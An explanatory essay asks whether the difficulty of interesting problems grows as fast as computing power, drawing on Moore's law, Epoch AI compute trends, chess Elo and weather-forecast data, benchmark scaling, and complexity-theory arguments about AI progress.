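# Does the Difficulty of Interesting Problems Grow as Fast as Computing Power?

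## The claim, and how fast computing power has grown

Computers have improved roughly exponentially since the middle of the twentieth century, yet much of what people do with them has improved at a steady, unremarkable pace. One explanation is that the problems worth solving get harder about as quickly as computers get better. Russell Wallace's *The Curve of Capability* (2010), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, begins with an example. In the late 1980s Wallace added half a megabyte of memory to an Amiga 500 home computer, and some twenty years later added 2,048 megabytes to a Dell PC. The second upgrade was about four thousand times larger, but the two felt about the same and were about equally useful. Each had doubled the machine's memory, and Wallace's general rule is that every doubling increases capability by about the same amount.

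One person's recollection of two upgrades is weak evidence. A reader of Wallace's post suspected that Wallace had noticed a couple of similar cases and then looked for more. Wallace denied this and said the examples came from fields already known for fast progress.

The economist Robin Hanson had raised the puzzle earlier, in a September 1998 mailing-list thread titled *Singularity*. He pointed out that processor speeds had risen enormously without much increase in the growth of world output. Hal Finney, a programmer on the same list, replied that the world might still have too little computing power for it to contribute significantly. This rival explanation does not require problems to be getting harder.

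The claim is that the difficulty of the problems people care about grows about as fast as computing power, so progress feels no faster. Computing power, or compute, is the number of basic operations machines can carry out, per second or in total.

### Three claims that often travel together

People who find this plausible usually have one of three things in mind, and often slide between them.

a) Costs rise steeply with problem size, so the size of problem that a computer can solve grows slowly. Problem size means the number of parts in a problem, such as the stops on a delivery route. A planner who checks every possible order of seven stops has 5,040 orders to check; with eight stops there are 40,320. A computer eight times as fast therefore manages one more stop in the same time. Jaron Lanier's *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), an essay by a computer scientist sceptical of grand predictions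 about computing, makes the general point that doubling a problem usually far more than doubles the time it takes.

b) People choose larger problems as their machines improve. An engineer with a faster computer runs a more detailed simulation and waits just as long for the answer. Something similar can happen without any gain in ambition: one programmer who read Wallace's post blamed wasteful, gimmicky software for the fact that modern computers don't feel faster. Waste of that kind uses up computing power, but it would be odd to call it difficulty.

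c) New discoveries need ever more effort. Here the difficulty lies in finding the next idea, whatever the computers are doing. A summary of David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a philosopher's critique of the idea that AI will improve itself explosively, gives drug and agricultural research as fields where extra spending has brought rapidly diminishing returns.

Each of these can be true without the others. The number of possible delivery routes grows steeply with the number of stops, but a firm with seven deliveries a day has no reason to plan for eight. Film-makers moved to sharper pictures as computers improved, although the computation needed for many operations on a picture grows only in proportion to the number of pixels. And a drug programme can need more chemists and more trials every decade while its spending on computing stays trivial.

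The three also call for different evidence. Mathematics can show how steeply the required computation grows with the size of a problem, at least for a given method. Showing that people choose larger problems requires evidence of their behaviour, and showing that discoveries take increasing effort requires historical records. Proving one does not support the other two. One objection applies only to the choice of larger problems. In the argument under Wallace's post, a reader complained that someone can always find a bigger problem of which the old one was a 5% part, but the old problem is still solved. If people feel no progress because they keep choosing larger problems, they have still made progress.

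### Exponentials, logarithms and power laws

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period of time, as in 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double. Ten doublings multiply the starting value by 1,024, and twenty multiply it by about a million.

In *Views and Feelings*, Steven Pemberton, a computer scientist in Amsterdam, illustrates this by asking readers to draw a line dividing a sheet of paper in half, then divide one of the halves in half, and continue for as long as the pen allows. The largest space represents a new computer today, and each successively smaller space represents a new computer from one doubling time earlier. Today's computer takes up more paper than all its predecessors put together.

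The base-2 logarithm of a number counts the doublings needed to reach it from 1. The logarithm of 8 is 3, because 1 doubled three times is 8. Wallace's two upgrades differ by a factor of 4,096, which has a logarithm of 12. Twelve doublings in a little over twenty years works out to two years or slightly less per doubling.

In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. For example, doubling the side of a square quadruples its area, whatever the square's size. The output equals the input raised to some power γ. When γ is below 1, returns diminish. With γ = ½, the input has to quadruple for the output to double.

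Suppose that the output of one task is the logarithm of computing power, and the output of another is the square root of computing power.

| Computing power | Logarithmic output | Power-law output (γ = ½) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 256 | 8 | 16 |
| about a million | 20 | about 1,000 |

The logarithm and the power law are indistinguishable over the first few doublings of computing power, but they differ greatly after twenty. When computing power grows exponentially, output rises by the same amount every year under the logarithm, while under the power law it grows exponentially, with a longer doubling time than computing power.

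A reader noticed that Wallace's phrase "the same increase" could mean the same amount or the same percentage. Wallace chose the percentage, which makes the rule a power law. Capability then grows exponentially when computing power does, and progress feels steady only to someone who judges it in percentages. The growth may still be too slow to notice. If computing power doubles every two years and the exponent γ is 0.1, capability rises by about 3.5% a year and takes twenty years to double.

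There is better evidence for the logarithmic version than the two memory upgrades. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) examined records of performance and computing use in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. It found that exponential increases in computing power went with linear improvements in these five fields, whereas economists usually assume a power law between inputs and outputs.

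### How fast computing power has grown

Moore's law began in 1965, when Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years, which held up very well. Intel's 8008 processor of 1972 had 3,500 transistors, the tiny switches that carry out a chip's computations. Apple's M1 Ultra of 2022, which is two chips joined together, had 114 billion. That is about 25 doublings in fifty years.

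People also use "Moore's law" to mean growth in the computing speed a buyer gets for the same price. Pemberton states it as a doubling every 18 months. Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, puts it at 60% growth a year, which is about the same rate.

Growth in computing power has slowed more for some kinds of work than for others. The clock speed of ordinary processors has risen little since the mid-2000s, and manufacturers have relied on putting more processors side by side, which helps only when a task can be split into parts. Thompson and colleagues describe Moore's law as breaking down. But on Nvidia's data-centre chips, the speed of the low-precision 16-bit arithmetic common in AI doubled about every 1.4 years from the mid-2000s to 2025. Over the same period, the speed of the high-precision 64-bit arithmetic that many scientific simulations need doubled every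 two to nearly four years, and memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double.

Computing power has grown fastest in AI. The usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to create a model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks these figures, puts training compute at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations for AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that set off the current boom, and 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The largest known training run as of mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations by Epoch AI's estimate. Training compute grew by a factor of about a billion, or thirty doublings, in the less than thirteen years between AlexNet and Grok 4. The same growth would take sixty years at the Moore's law pace of one doubling every two years.

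The current rates come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Pemberton's version of Moore's law is in the first row for comparison.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computer speed at constant price (Moore's law) | 1.6× | 18 months |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
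| Cost of training frontier models | 3.5× | 6.6 months |
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |

Computing performance per dollar has grown slightly more slowly than under the old Moore's law, and unevenly. Epoch AI found that it was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The fivefold yearly growth in training compute comes mostly from higher spending. Training costs grew by a factor of 3.5 a year and performance per dollar by 1.49, which multiply to 5.2, close to the observed 5. This attributes about three quarters of the doublings to higher spending and one quarter to better chips, though it is only a rough check because the periods don't match exactly.

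Spending can't multiply by 3.5 every year for long. Investment in AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, which also says the top laboratories' computing power has been growing faster than the world's total stock of AI computing power. That can continue only while other users hold a large share of the stock, and afterward the laboratories' growth will depend much more on how many chips the industry makes. Training runs have also been getting longer, by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI estimates that they will reach the longest length that makes economic sense, about nine months, around 2027 (with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029). Developers could then use more chips instead of longer runs, if they can get them. If spending stopped growing and nothing else changed, training compute would take about four times as long to double, 1.7 years instead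 of 5.2 months.

"As fast as computing power" can therefore mean different speeds. If problems get harder at the pace of Moore's law, the computing power AI developers use should have been growing faster than the difficulty for over a decade.

### Slower, steady or faster

Whether progress slows, holds steady or accelerates depends on how fast the computation needed for the next improvement grows compared with the computing power available. We can illustrate this with a machine that can initially do one operation in the time allowed and whose speed doubles repeatedly. We then count the improvements it can achieve under three different rules for how many operations the nth improvement requires.

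| Operations needed for the nth improvement | After 4 doublings | After 9 doublings | After 16 doublings | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to the power n² | 2 | 3 | 4 | slows |
| 2 to the power n | 4 | 9 | 16 | stays steady |
| n² | 4 | 22 | 256 | accelerates |

The middle row shows the claim, that each improvement requires a fixed multiple of the computing power the last one needed. The multiple need not be two. If it were ten, improvements would arrive about 3.3 doublings of computing power apart, which is slower but still regular. As long as computing power keeps doubling at a steady rate, progress slows over time only if the multiple itself keeps growing.

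In a field where progress is slowing, the gaps between notable improvements get longer even though hardware is improving as fast as ever. A field progressing steadily makes equal gains each year on some fixed scale, using exponentially more computing. In an accelerating field, each year's gain is larger than the last. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil argues that technology in general is accelerating, and that even the rate of exponential growth is growing exponentially.

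The speed at which computing power doubles also matters. Under the middle row, a field whose computing power grows fivefold a year gets about 2.3 improvements a year. If the doubling time stretches to 1.7 years, that drops to about 0.6, even though the problems are no harder. Thompson and colleagues expect a similar slowdown in many fields, because once computing power stops getting cheaper, each further gain costs exponentially more money and buyers eventually stop paying. Progress could instead speed up if computers accelerated their own improvement. Wallace observed that each generation of computers helps to design the next, but he thought this led only to steady exponential growth.

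All these counts depend on people being able to agree on what one improvement is. A reader of *The Curve of Capability* compared the memory upgrades to loudness, since a sound with ten times the energy seems only a bit louder. If people perceive progress the way they hear sound, two upgrades that differ four-thousandfold could feel identical even if the later one did far more.

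## Ways of measuring how hard a problem is

Whether difficulty keeps pace with computing power depends on how difficulty is measured. Weather forecasting at NOAA, the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, got harder if difficulty is measured in computer operations. NOAA's computing power grew by about 48% a year between 1956 and 2017, according to Thompson and colleagues, so each generation of forecasts took far more operations than the last. But by staff size, the job looks slightly easier, because NOAA's staff shrank from nearly 13,000 in 1997 to 11,000 in 2015. Meanwhile, the average error of a three-day temperature forecast fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017.

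### Six yardsticks

Problem size is easy to count and doesn't depend on the computer used, but it only works for comparing problems of the same kind. Stops on a route can't be converted into atoms in a molecule. Even within a field, there can be several ways to count. If a weather model's grid becomes twice as fine in all three dimensions, the problem is twice as large measured by resolution, or eight times as large measured by the number of cells. Size also leaves out how much work each extra part adds. With ten possible moves at each turn, a chess program that looks six moves ahead instead of four searches only 50% deeper but has to evaluate a million positions instead of ten thousand.

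Counting the operations needed fixes that, and the unit is the same in every field. The count is also the same whether a person or a computer does the work. Alan Turing's chess algorithm took 15 to 30 minutes per move when worked out by hand, and would take under five milliseconds on a 2017 computer. But the count depends on the method as well as the problem. A moderate-sized protein might have 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes, and a program that checked each one would never finish. The heaviest computation that Thompson and colleagues found in the protein-prediction contests used about 10²² operations. The count therefore has to assume the best method known so far, and one new idea can suddenly make a problem much easier. The count is also of little use where computing isn't the obstacle, as in a drug trial.

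Human working time is easier to grasp. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, uses it to measure an AI system's time horizon, the length of task (in a human expert's time) at which the system succeeds half the time. But making a task ten times longer doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. They estimated how hard each task was for AI mainly from which systems had solved it, then compared that with the human time. Difficulty generally rose with human time, but it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

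The human times are imprecise too. METR typically had about four people attempt each task and averaged only the successful attempts. For 29% of tasks, it had no usable measurements and relied on an expert's estimate. Longer tasks are expensive to time. Lee (2026) calculates in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Human time isn't a good measure in every field, and METR found that it correlated poorly with AI success on video understanding. A task's length also depends on who does it, since a specialist may finish in an afternoon what takes a beginner a month.

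Nobody can list in advance the operations a discovery will take, so people often count researchers instead. Research productivity, the rate of progress divided by research effort, depends on this count. Headcounts are available for most fields, but they reflect budgets as well as difficulty. A field may hire because a government became interested in it, or shrink because computers took over some of the work. Computers taking over work could be part of what happened at NOAA, although many of its employees don't work on forecasts.

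A test score measures performance on a fixed set of questions, and it is uninformative near the bottom and top of its range. Lee gives the history of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from history to genetics. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Guessing earns 25%, and about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. Scores rose little after 2023 because they were already close to that limit, not because progress had stalled.

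Pretraining loss measures how badly a language model predicts unseen text, and it doesn't depend on a list of exam questions. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it leaves out whatever a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches skills such as solving science problems and writing code. High scores also don't guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that scored highest on Epoch AI's capability index, met its standard for an employee.

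Economic value lets us compare different problems in a common unit, money. One estimate puts the value of weather forecasts to the US economy at $31.5 billion a year, and an oil company can calculate what a dry well costs. But value is a poor guide to difficulty, because a simple calculation can be worth a fortune and a proof that took decades may have no buyer. Value also depends on the available alternatives. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that, in one sample, a capability gain equal to a year's progress at the frontier was associated with nearly ten times the demand for an AI model. A model whose capability stays the same can therefore lose most of its market within a year or so, even though the problems it solves are as hard as before.

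### Steps and ratios

People who agree on how to measure difficulty can still disagree about how fast it is growing. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, only differences are meaningful. The rise from 10°C to 20°C equals the rise from 20°C to 30°C, but 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because 0°C is just the freezing point of water. A ratio scale, such as time, has a real zero, so a 20-minute task takes twice as long as a 10-minute one. Taking logarithms turns equal ratios into equal steps, so the same history can look like exponential progress on an ordinary graph and steady progress on a logarithmic one.

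Chess is a good example. The Elo system rates players so that a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the stronger player, with a draw counting as half a win. In general:

odds = 10^(rating gap / 400)

Thompson and colleagues found that ten times the computing power went with 242 more Elo points, which multiplies the odds of winning by 10^(242/400), or about 4. By this relationship, if two identical programs play each other and one gets ten times the computing power, its odds of winning rise from even to about 4 to 1.

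| Computing power | Elo gain | Odds against the original | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10× | 242 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 100× | 484 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1,000× | 726 | 65 to 1 | 98.5% |

All three columns describe the same games, but the rating rises in equal steps, the odds multiply by the same factor with each step, and the expected score levels off as it approaches 100%.

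If computing power increases by a factor C, the rating rises by 242 × log₁₀ C. Putting that into the formula for the odds gives C^(242/400), or roughly C^0.6, a power law in which each doubling of computing power multiplies the odds by about 1.5. "Linear gains from exponential computing power" and "a power law in winning odds" therefore describe the same finding in chess, and whether programs have improved steadily or exponentially depends on whether improvement is measured in rating points or odds. Neither unit measures how much better a program has become in any other sense, since a program that wins four games for every one it loses isn't necessarily four times as good at chess.

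Weather forecasts work in much the same way. Small errors in the description of today's weather grow roughly exponentially as a forecast runs forward, until they swamp it. Suppose they double every two days. If today's error is one sixteenth of the largest error users can tolerate, it takes four doublings to reach the limit, and the forecast is useful for eight days. Halving today's error adds two days, and halving it again adds another two:

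useful days = 2 × log₂(largest tolerable error / today's error)

A forecasting service that halved its starting error every ten years would improve its accuracy exponentially, but its users would gain two days of useful forecast per decade.

The historical data fit this pattern fairly well. Thompson and colleagues fitted a line relating forecast error to the logarithm of computing power, separately for forecasts three to seven days ahead. According to these lines, a four-day forecast with an error of 5 degrees Fahrenheit takes about 30 times as much computing power as a three-day forecast with the same error. A five-day forecast takes about 700 times as much as the three-day forecast, a six-day forecast 36,000 times and a seven-day forecast a million times. Each extra day multiplies the computing power needed by very roughly thirty. Satellites and forecasting methods improved over the same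 decades, so computing power alone would probably have reduced the error less.

### Putting tests and AI systems on one scale

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. It resembles Elo, with questions in place of opponents. A student's chance of answering correctly depends on the gap between the student's ability and the question's difficulty, so both are on the same scale.

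Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, with whole benchmarks (standard tests for AI) in place of single questions. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the AI system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that determines how sharply the benchmark separates weaker systems from stronger ones. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A system whose capability rises from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Raw scores would therefore make progress look more than twice as fast on ARC-AGI.

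Nobody observes C, D or α directly, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks. Two systems that never took the same test can still be compared if other systems' results link their tests.

The formula uses only the gap between C and D, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Multiplying them all by ten also changes nothing if every slope is divided by ten. Someone therefore has to choose a zero and a unit. Ho and colleagues gave a benchmark called WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI now fixes the same two models at 130 and 150. GPT-5's capability is 46% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the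 old scale and 15% higher on the new one, but neither percentage is meaningful because both depend on where the zero was set.

Changing a scale's zero or unit doesn't affect how its gaps compare with each other. Epoch AI intends a 10-point gain to be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale, whether from 100 to 110 or from 140 to 150. This is hard to establish because the size of the steps depends on the S-shaped curve in the formula, which is assumed to have the same basic shape for every benchmark. A different curve could rank the systems in the same order but make some gaps larger and others smaller. The choice of benchmarks seems to matter less. The capability measure in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* was built from a different set and had a correlation of 0.95 with Epoch AI's index.

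The index is a scale of steps, and METR's time horizon is a scale of ratios. Ho and colleagues found a formula that converts one into the other:

time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

On the index's original scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. By the formula, that gap of 1.05 corresponds to a 48-fold increase in time horizon. METR's own figures, about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5, give a factor of 45. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to METR's data, so the close match doesn't independently confirm it. The formula does explain how one person can see linear progress in AI while another sees exponential progress. The best systems gained about 0.55 units a year on the index, which corresponds to multiplying the time horizon by 7.6 each year.

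### Problems that stop being interesting

People often lose interest in a problem once it is solved, so "interesting" could be defined as unsolved but within reach. As faster computers solve the easiest of these problems, harder ones that used to look hopeless take their place. Under this definition, the difficulty of interesting problems always grows as fast as computers' abilities, so no record of progress could count against the claim.

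AI benchmarks get harder over time because the people who write them make them harder. A test is useless for comparing systems if they all score near zero or all score 90%, so researchers keep writing tests on which scores will fall in between. By 2026 companies had stopped reporting scores on MMLU, and its lead author had co-written a much harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, on which the best model at its release scored 13.4%, by Lee's account. Someone who looked only at the newest test would have seen AI struggling in both 2020 and 2025. When Ho and colleagues put the tests on one scale, they found that the systems' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulty had both risen over time.

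### What a fixed yardstick would require

Researchers could test the claim by drawing up the list of problems in advance and keeping the solved ones on it. The standard for a solution has to stay the same, and the list has to run from easy problems to ones far out of reach, or it will saturate as MMLU did. Researchers would also need to record the methods used, since a better algorithm can solve a problem without extra computing power. They could then count how many problems they solve with each doubling of computing power, a number that should stay constant if the claim is true.

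Whoever writes the list can still shape the result. Twenty near-identical problems would all be solved at about the same time, which would look like a burst of progress. The problems therefore need weights from an independent source, such as what people would have paid for each solution when the list was made. Even then, mathematicians and oil companies would write different lists, and could get different answers without either being wrong.

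Oil exploration has a more consistent measure of success than most fields, because a well is either dry or it isn't. Thompson and colleagues studied BP's exploratory offshore wells. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a success rate 43 percentage points higher, but with computing power held constant, the rate fell by 14 points a year as the easier sites were used up. On those figures, BP needed about 2.1 times as much computing power each year to keep its success rate level, but its computing power grew by a factor of about 1.8 a year between 1999 and 2020.

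That is roughly what the claim predicts, but the evidence is thin. It comes from 33 observations at one company, after the researchers dropped three others for lack of usable data. BP's computing power also rose fairly steadily over time, so the benefit of computing is hard to separate from the yearly decline, and if the benefit is overestimated, the decline will be too. BP also chose where to drill. If better seismic models led it to attempt sites it would once have ruled out, part of the growing difficulty came from that choice.

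## How the cost of a problem grows with its size

BP's wells became harder to find because the easy sites ran out. Many other problems get harder simply because they get bigger. For these, a cost function, which can be derived mathematically, gives the number of operations needed to solve a problem of a given size. The cost function and the growth rate of computing power together determine how fast the size of the largest solvable problem grows.

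### From growing computing power to growing problems

Suppose that computing power at time t is C₀e^(gt), where C₀ is the starting amount and g is the growth rate. Suppose also that a problem of size n costs a·n^k operations, where a and k are fixed numbers. Computer scientists call such a cost polynomial. The largest problem a computer can handle is the one that uses up all its operations:

a·n^k = C₀e^(gt)

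Dividing by a and taking the kth root gives

n = (C₀/a)^(1/k) × e^(gt/k)

Solvable size therefore still grows exponentially, but at the rate g/k instead of g, so it takes k times as long to double as computing power does. If computing power doubles every two years and the computation needed grows with the cube of problem size, solvable size doubles every six years. The constant a affects the starting size but not the growth rate.

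If the cost is itself exponential in n, say a·2^n, the result is different:

a·2^n = C₀e^(gt)

n = log₂(C₀/a) + gt/ln 2

When each added item doubles the computation a problem requires, the largest solvable size grows by the same number of items each year. Each doubling of computing power adds one item, whether the computer could previously handle twenty or twenty thousand.

The table applies both results to a thousandfold rise in computing power, which takes about twenty years at one doubling every two years.

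| Cost | Solvable size after a thousandfold rise | Growth in solvable size |
|---|---|---|
| n | 1,000 times as large | doubles every 2 years |
| n² | 32 times | doubles every 4 years |
| n³ | 10 times | doubles every 6 years |
| n⁴ | 5.6 times | doubles every 8 years |
| n⁷ | 2.7 times | doubles every 14 years |
| 2^n | 10 more items | 1 item every 2 years |

Progress is steady only in the last row if measured by the number of items added, and in every other row if measured as a percentage. The percentage gain shrinks in the last row because ten more items is a 50% gain on 20 items but only 1% on 1,000. Steeply rising costs are therefore not enough to support the claim. With a cost of n⁷, solvable size grows slowly at first, but it still grows a thousandfold in 140 years if computing power keeps doubling.

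### Six real problems

| Problem | What n counts | Approximate cost | Effect of a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | items in the list | n log n | from 1 million items to about 680 million |
| Weather simulation | grid cells along each side | n⁴ | a grid 5.6 times as fine |
| Full simulation of turbulence | Reynolds number | n³ | 10 times the Reynolds number |
| Accurate quantum chemistry | atoms | n⁷ | 2.7 times as many atoms |
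| Exact route planning | stops | 2^n | 10 more stops |
| 3-SAT, best guarantee before October 2026 | variables | 1.307^n | 26 more variables |

Sorting takes so little computation that a computer can sort just about any amount of data, as Gwern Branwen points out in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on what complexity theory implies for AI. The n log n running time applies to methods that compare items with one another. Methods designed for a particular kind of data, such as whole numbers, can sort even faster, in time roughly proportional to n.

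A weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and calculates how each one changes over a short time step. Halving the grid spacing in all three dimensions gives eight times as many cells. The time steps usually have to be halved too, or the weather could cross more than a whole cell in one step, so the model needs sixteen times as much computation. If forecasters halve only the horizontal spacing, along with the time steps, it needs eight times as much. At NOAA, computing power grew by about 48% a year, which would have let forecasters halve the spacing in all three dimensions every seven years if they had used all the growth for that.

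Simulating turbulence fully takes a lot of computation because large eddies break up into smaller ones, and the simulation has to include them all. The Reynolds number measures how strongly a flow's momentum outweighs the fluid's viscosity, and it is higher for faster flows and larger objects. The standard estimate, which goes back to the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov's work in 1941, is that the largest eddies are wider than the smallest by a factor of the Reynolds number to the power ¾. A grid fine enough for the smallest eddies needs that many cells along each of its three sides, and the simulation needs about that many time steps. The amount of computation is the product of these four factors, so it grows as the cube of the Reynolds number.

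In quantum chemistry, the amount of computational work depends on how accurately the method models interactions between electrons. For common approximate methods, the work grows as about n³, where n is the size of the molecule. For CCSD(T), which chemists often use as the standard for accuracy, it grows as about n⁷, so doubling the size of a molecule multiplies the work by 128. The work for an exact calculation grows exponentially with n.

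A route planner can avoid checking every order of stops by working out the shortest way to visit each possible group of stops, building the routes for larger groups from those for smaller ones. With 20 stops there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders but only about a million groups. Computing time still grows roughly as 2^n for n stops, and no known method guarantees the exact answer substantially faster on every map.

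3-SAT is a logic problem with n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether some choice of values meets every condition. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps. *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in an online list of open problems checked in August 2026, listed the record as about 1.307^n steps, for a method that makes some random choices. With 100 variables, that reduces the count from about 10³⁰ to 4 × 10¹¹, ignoring smaller factors, which brings the problem within reach of a computer even though the number of steps still grows exponentially.

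### The argument from chemistry

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, uses chemistry to argue that interesting problems get disproportionately harder as they grow. In *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears*, which Gwern quotes at length, he notes that chemistry is still hard even though computational chemistry began in the 1950s and a dollar now buys trillions of times more computing power than it did then. He attributes this to the fact that even the fastest methods, which are also the least accurate, need computation that grows with the square of the problem's size. In a follow-up, he lists exact route planning, the simulation of quantum systems and some kinds of protein folding as problems whose difficulty grows exponentially. He concludes that an AI would find it hard to design ever more intelligent successors.

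The benefit of a trillionfold increase in computing power, the figure Naam uses, depends heavily on the method. If the computation required grows as n², chemists can handle molecules a million times as large. If it grows as n⁷, the molecules can be about 52 times as large, and if it grows as 2^n, the increase adds 40 items. Chemists who were content with the crudest methods therefore gained far more than those who needed accuracy. Chemistry can also remain hard because chemists moved on to larger molecules and demanded better answers.

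The computation required can also grow more slowly than n². Distant electrons barely affect each other, and chemists have used this to develop approximate methods whose computation grows nearly in proportion to molecule size for large molecules.

Naam's argument belongs to a wider family of arguments from complexity theory, the study of how the resources needed for a computation grow with its size. These arguments often involve NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, and nobody has found a polynomial method for any NP-hard problem. Gwern reconstructs the argument against powerful AI in eight steps:

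1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are NP-hard or similarly difficult.
2. Such tasks are solvable only at small sizes.
3. The best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger problems than the others.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards have small long-term consequences.
6. An AI that becomes the best agent will therefore have small long-term consequences.
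7. If each AI has small consequences, all AIs together do too.
8. AI will therefore have only small long-term consequences.

Gwern accepts that the argument is valid, meaning its conclusion would follow if its premises were true, but considers each of the first five premises questionable or false. Replacing "the best agent" with "next year's computer" also turns the first four steps into an argument for the claim. On that argument, faster machines would solve slightly larger problems, with slightly greater benefit.

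### Worst cases and typical cases

Complexity theory usually measures the work needed in the worst case, on the hardest input of a given size. People with a particular job to do may never encounter that input. Quicksort, a popular sorting method, takes about n² steps to sort n items in the worst case, while merge sort never takes more than about n log n. Programmers often choose Quicksort anyway because it is usually faster.

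The gap is far larger for 3-SAT and its relatives. By the 1.307^n bound, a problem with 1,000 variables could take about 10¹¹⁶ operations. But Gwern cites work in which a program turned an airport planning problem into a logic problem with 1.46 million variables and 142 million conditions, and solved it. People routinely use such programs for computer security and to prove theorems. The programs work because real problems tend to have structure that lets them rule out huge numbers of combinations at once.

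Even problems without such structure can be easy. Whether a 3-SAT problem with randomly chosen conditions has a solution depends mostly on the ratio of conditions to variables. If the ratio is well below about 4.3, a solution almost certainly exists, and if it is well above, there is almost certainly none. In both ranges, the ratio alone is nearly always enough to give the right answer. The difficult cases are concentrated near 4.3.

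The largest route problem for which Gwern reports an exact solution had 85,900 cities. A method that takes 2^n steps for n cities would have needed a number of steps more than 25,000 digits long. Mathematicians solved it with methods that rule out nearly all possible routes without checking each one. These methods are not guaranteed to work on every map of that size, and some much smaller maps could be harder.

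So step 1 of the argument doesn't establish step 2, because a problem can be NP-hard and still be solvable at the sizes people care about. But typical cases aren't always easy. Cryptographers look for problems whose typical cases are hard, and an attacker who knows that a website uses Quicksort may be able to feed it the worst case. It takes experiments to find out which kind of case a particular industry faces.

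Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, made the related argument that some mathematical problems are so complicated that they will always challenge computers, so people who can work on them needn't fear for their jobs. Gwern replies that chess and Go are computationally hard in the same sense, and computers beat people at both. Recent results in mathematics are stronger evidence against Myhrvold's argument. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems, according to *Open No More* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity. The AI failed on more than 90% of the problems it tried, so hard ones remain. But the worst-case difficulty of finding proofs was no reason to expect it to fail on the 372 it solved.

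### Exact and approximate answers

An exact answer may also be unnecessary. The World Tour is a route problem with 1,904,711 cities, about 22 times as many as in the largest exact solution. By 2007, researchers had found a tour at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible, or 474 metres for every 1,000 kilometres.

Researchers can know this without knowing the shortest tour. They drop some of the rules a tour has to obey, which makes the problem easy enough to solve. The shortest tour can't be shorter than the best solution to this easier problem, so a real tour only slightly longer than that solution must be close to the best. Gwern notes that the last fraction of a percent can take enormous amounts of computation. A delivery firm would have little reason to pay for it, since traffic makes a much bigger difference.

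People can also change a problem to make it easier. Gwern's examples include painting lines on a warehouse floor so that robots always know where they are, and giving self-driving cars laser sensors so that they don't need vision as good as a human driver's.

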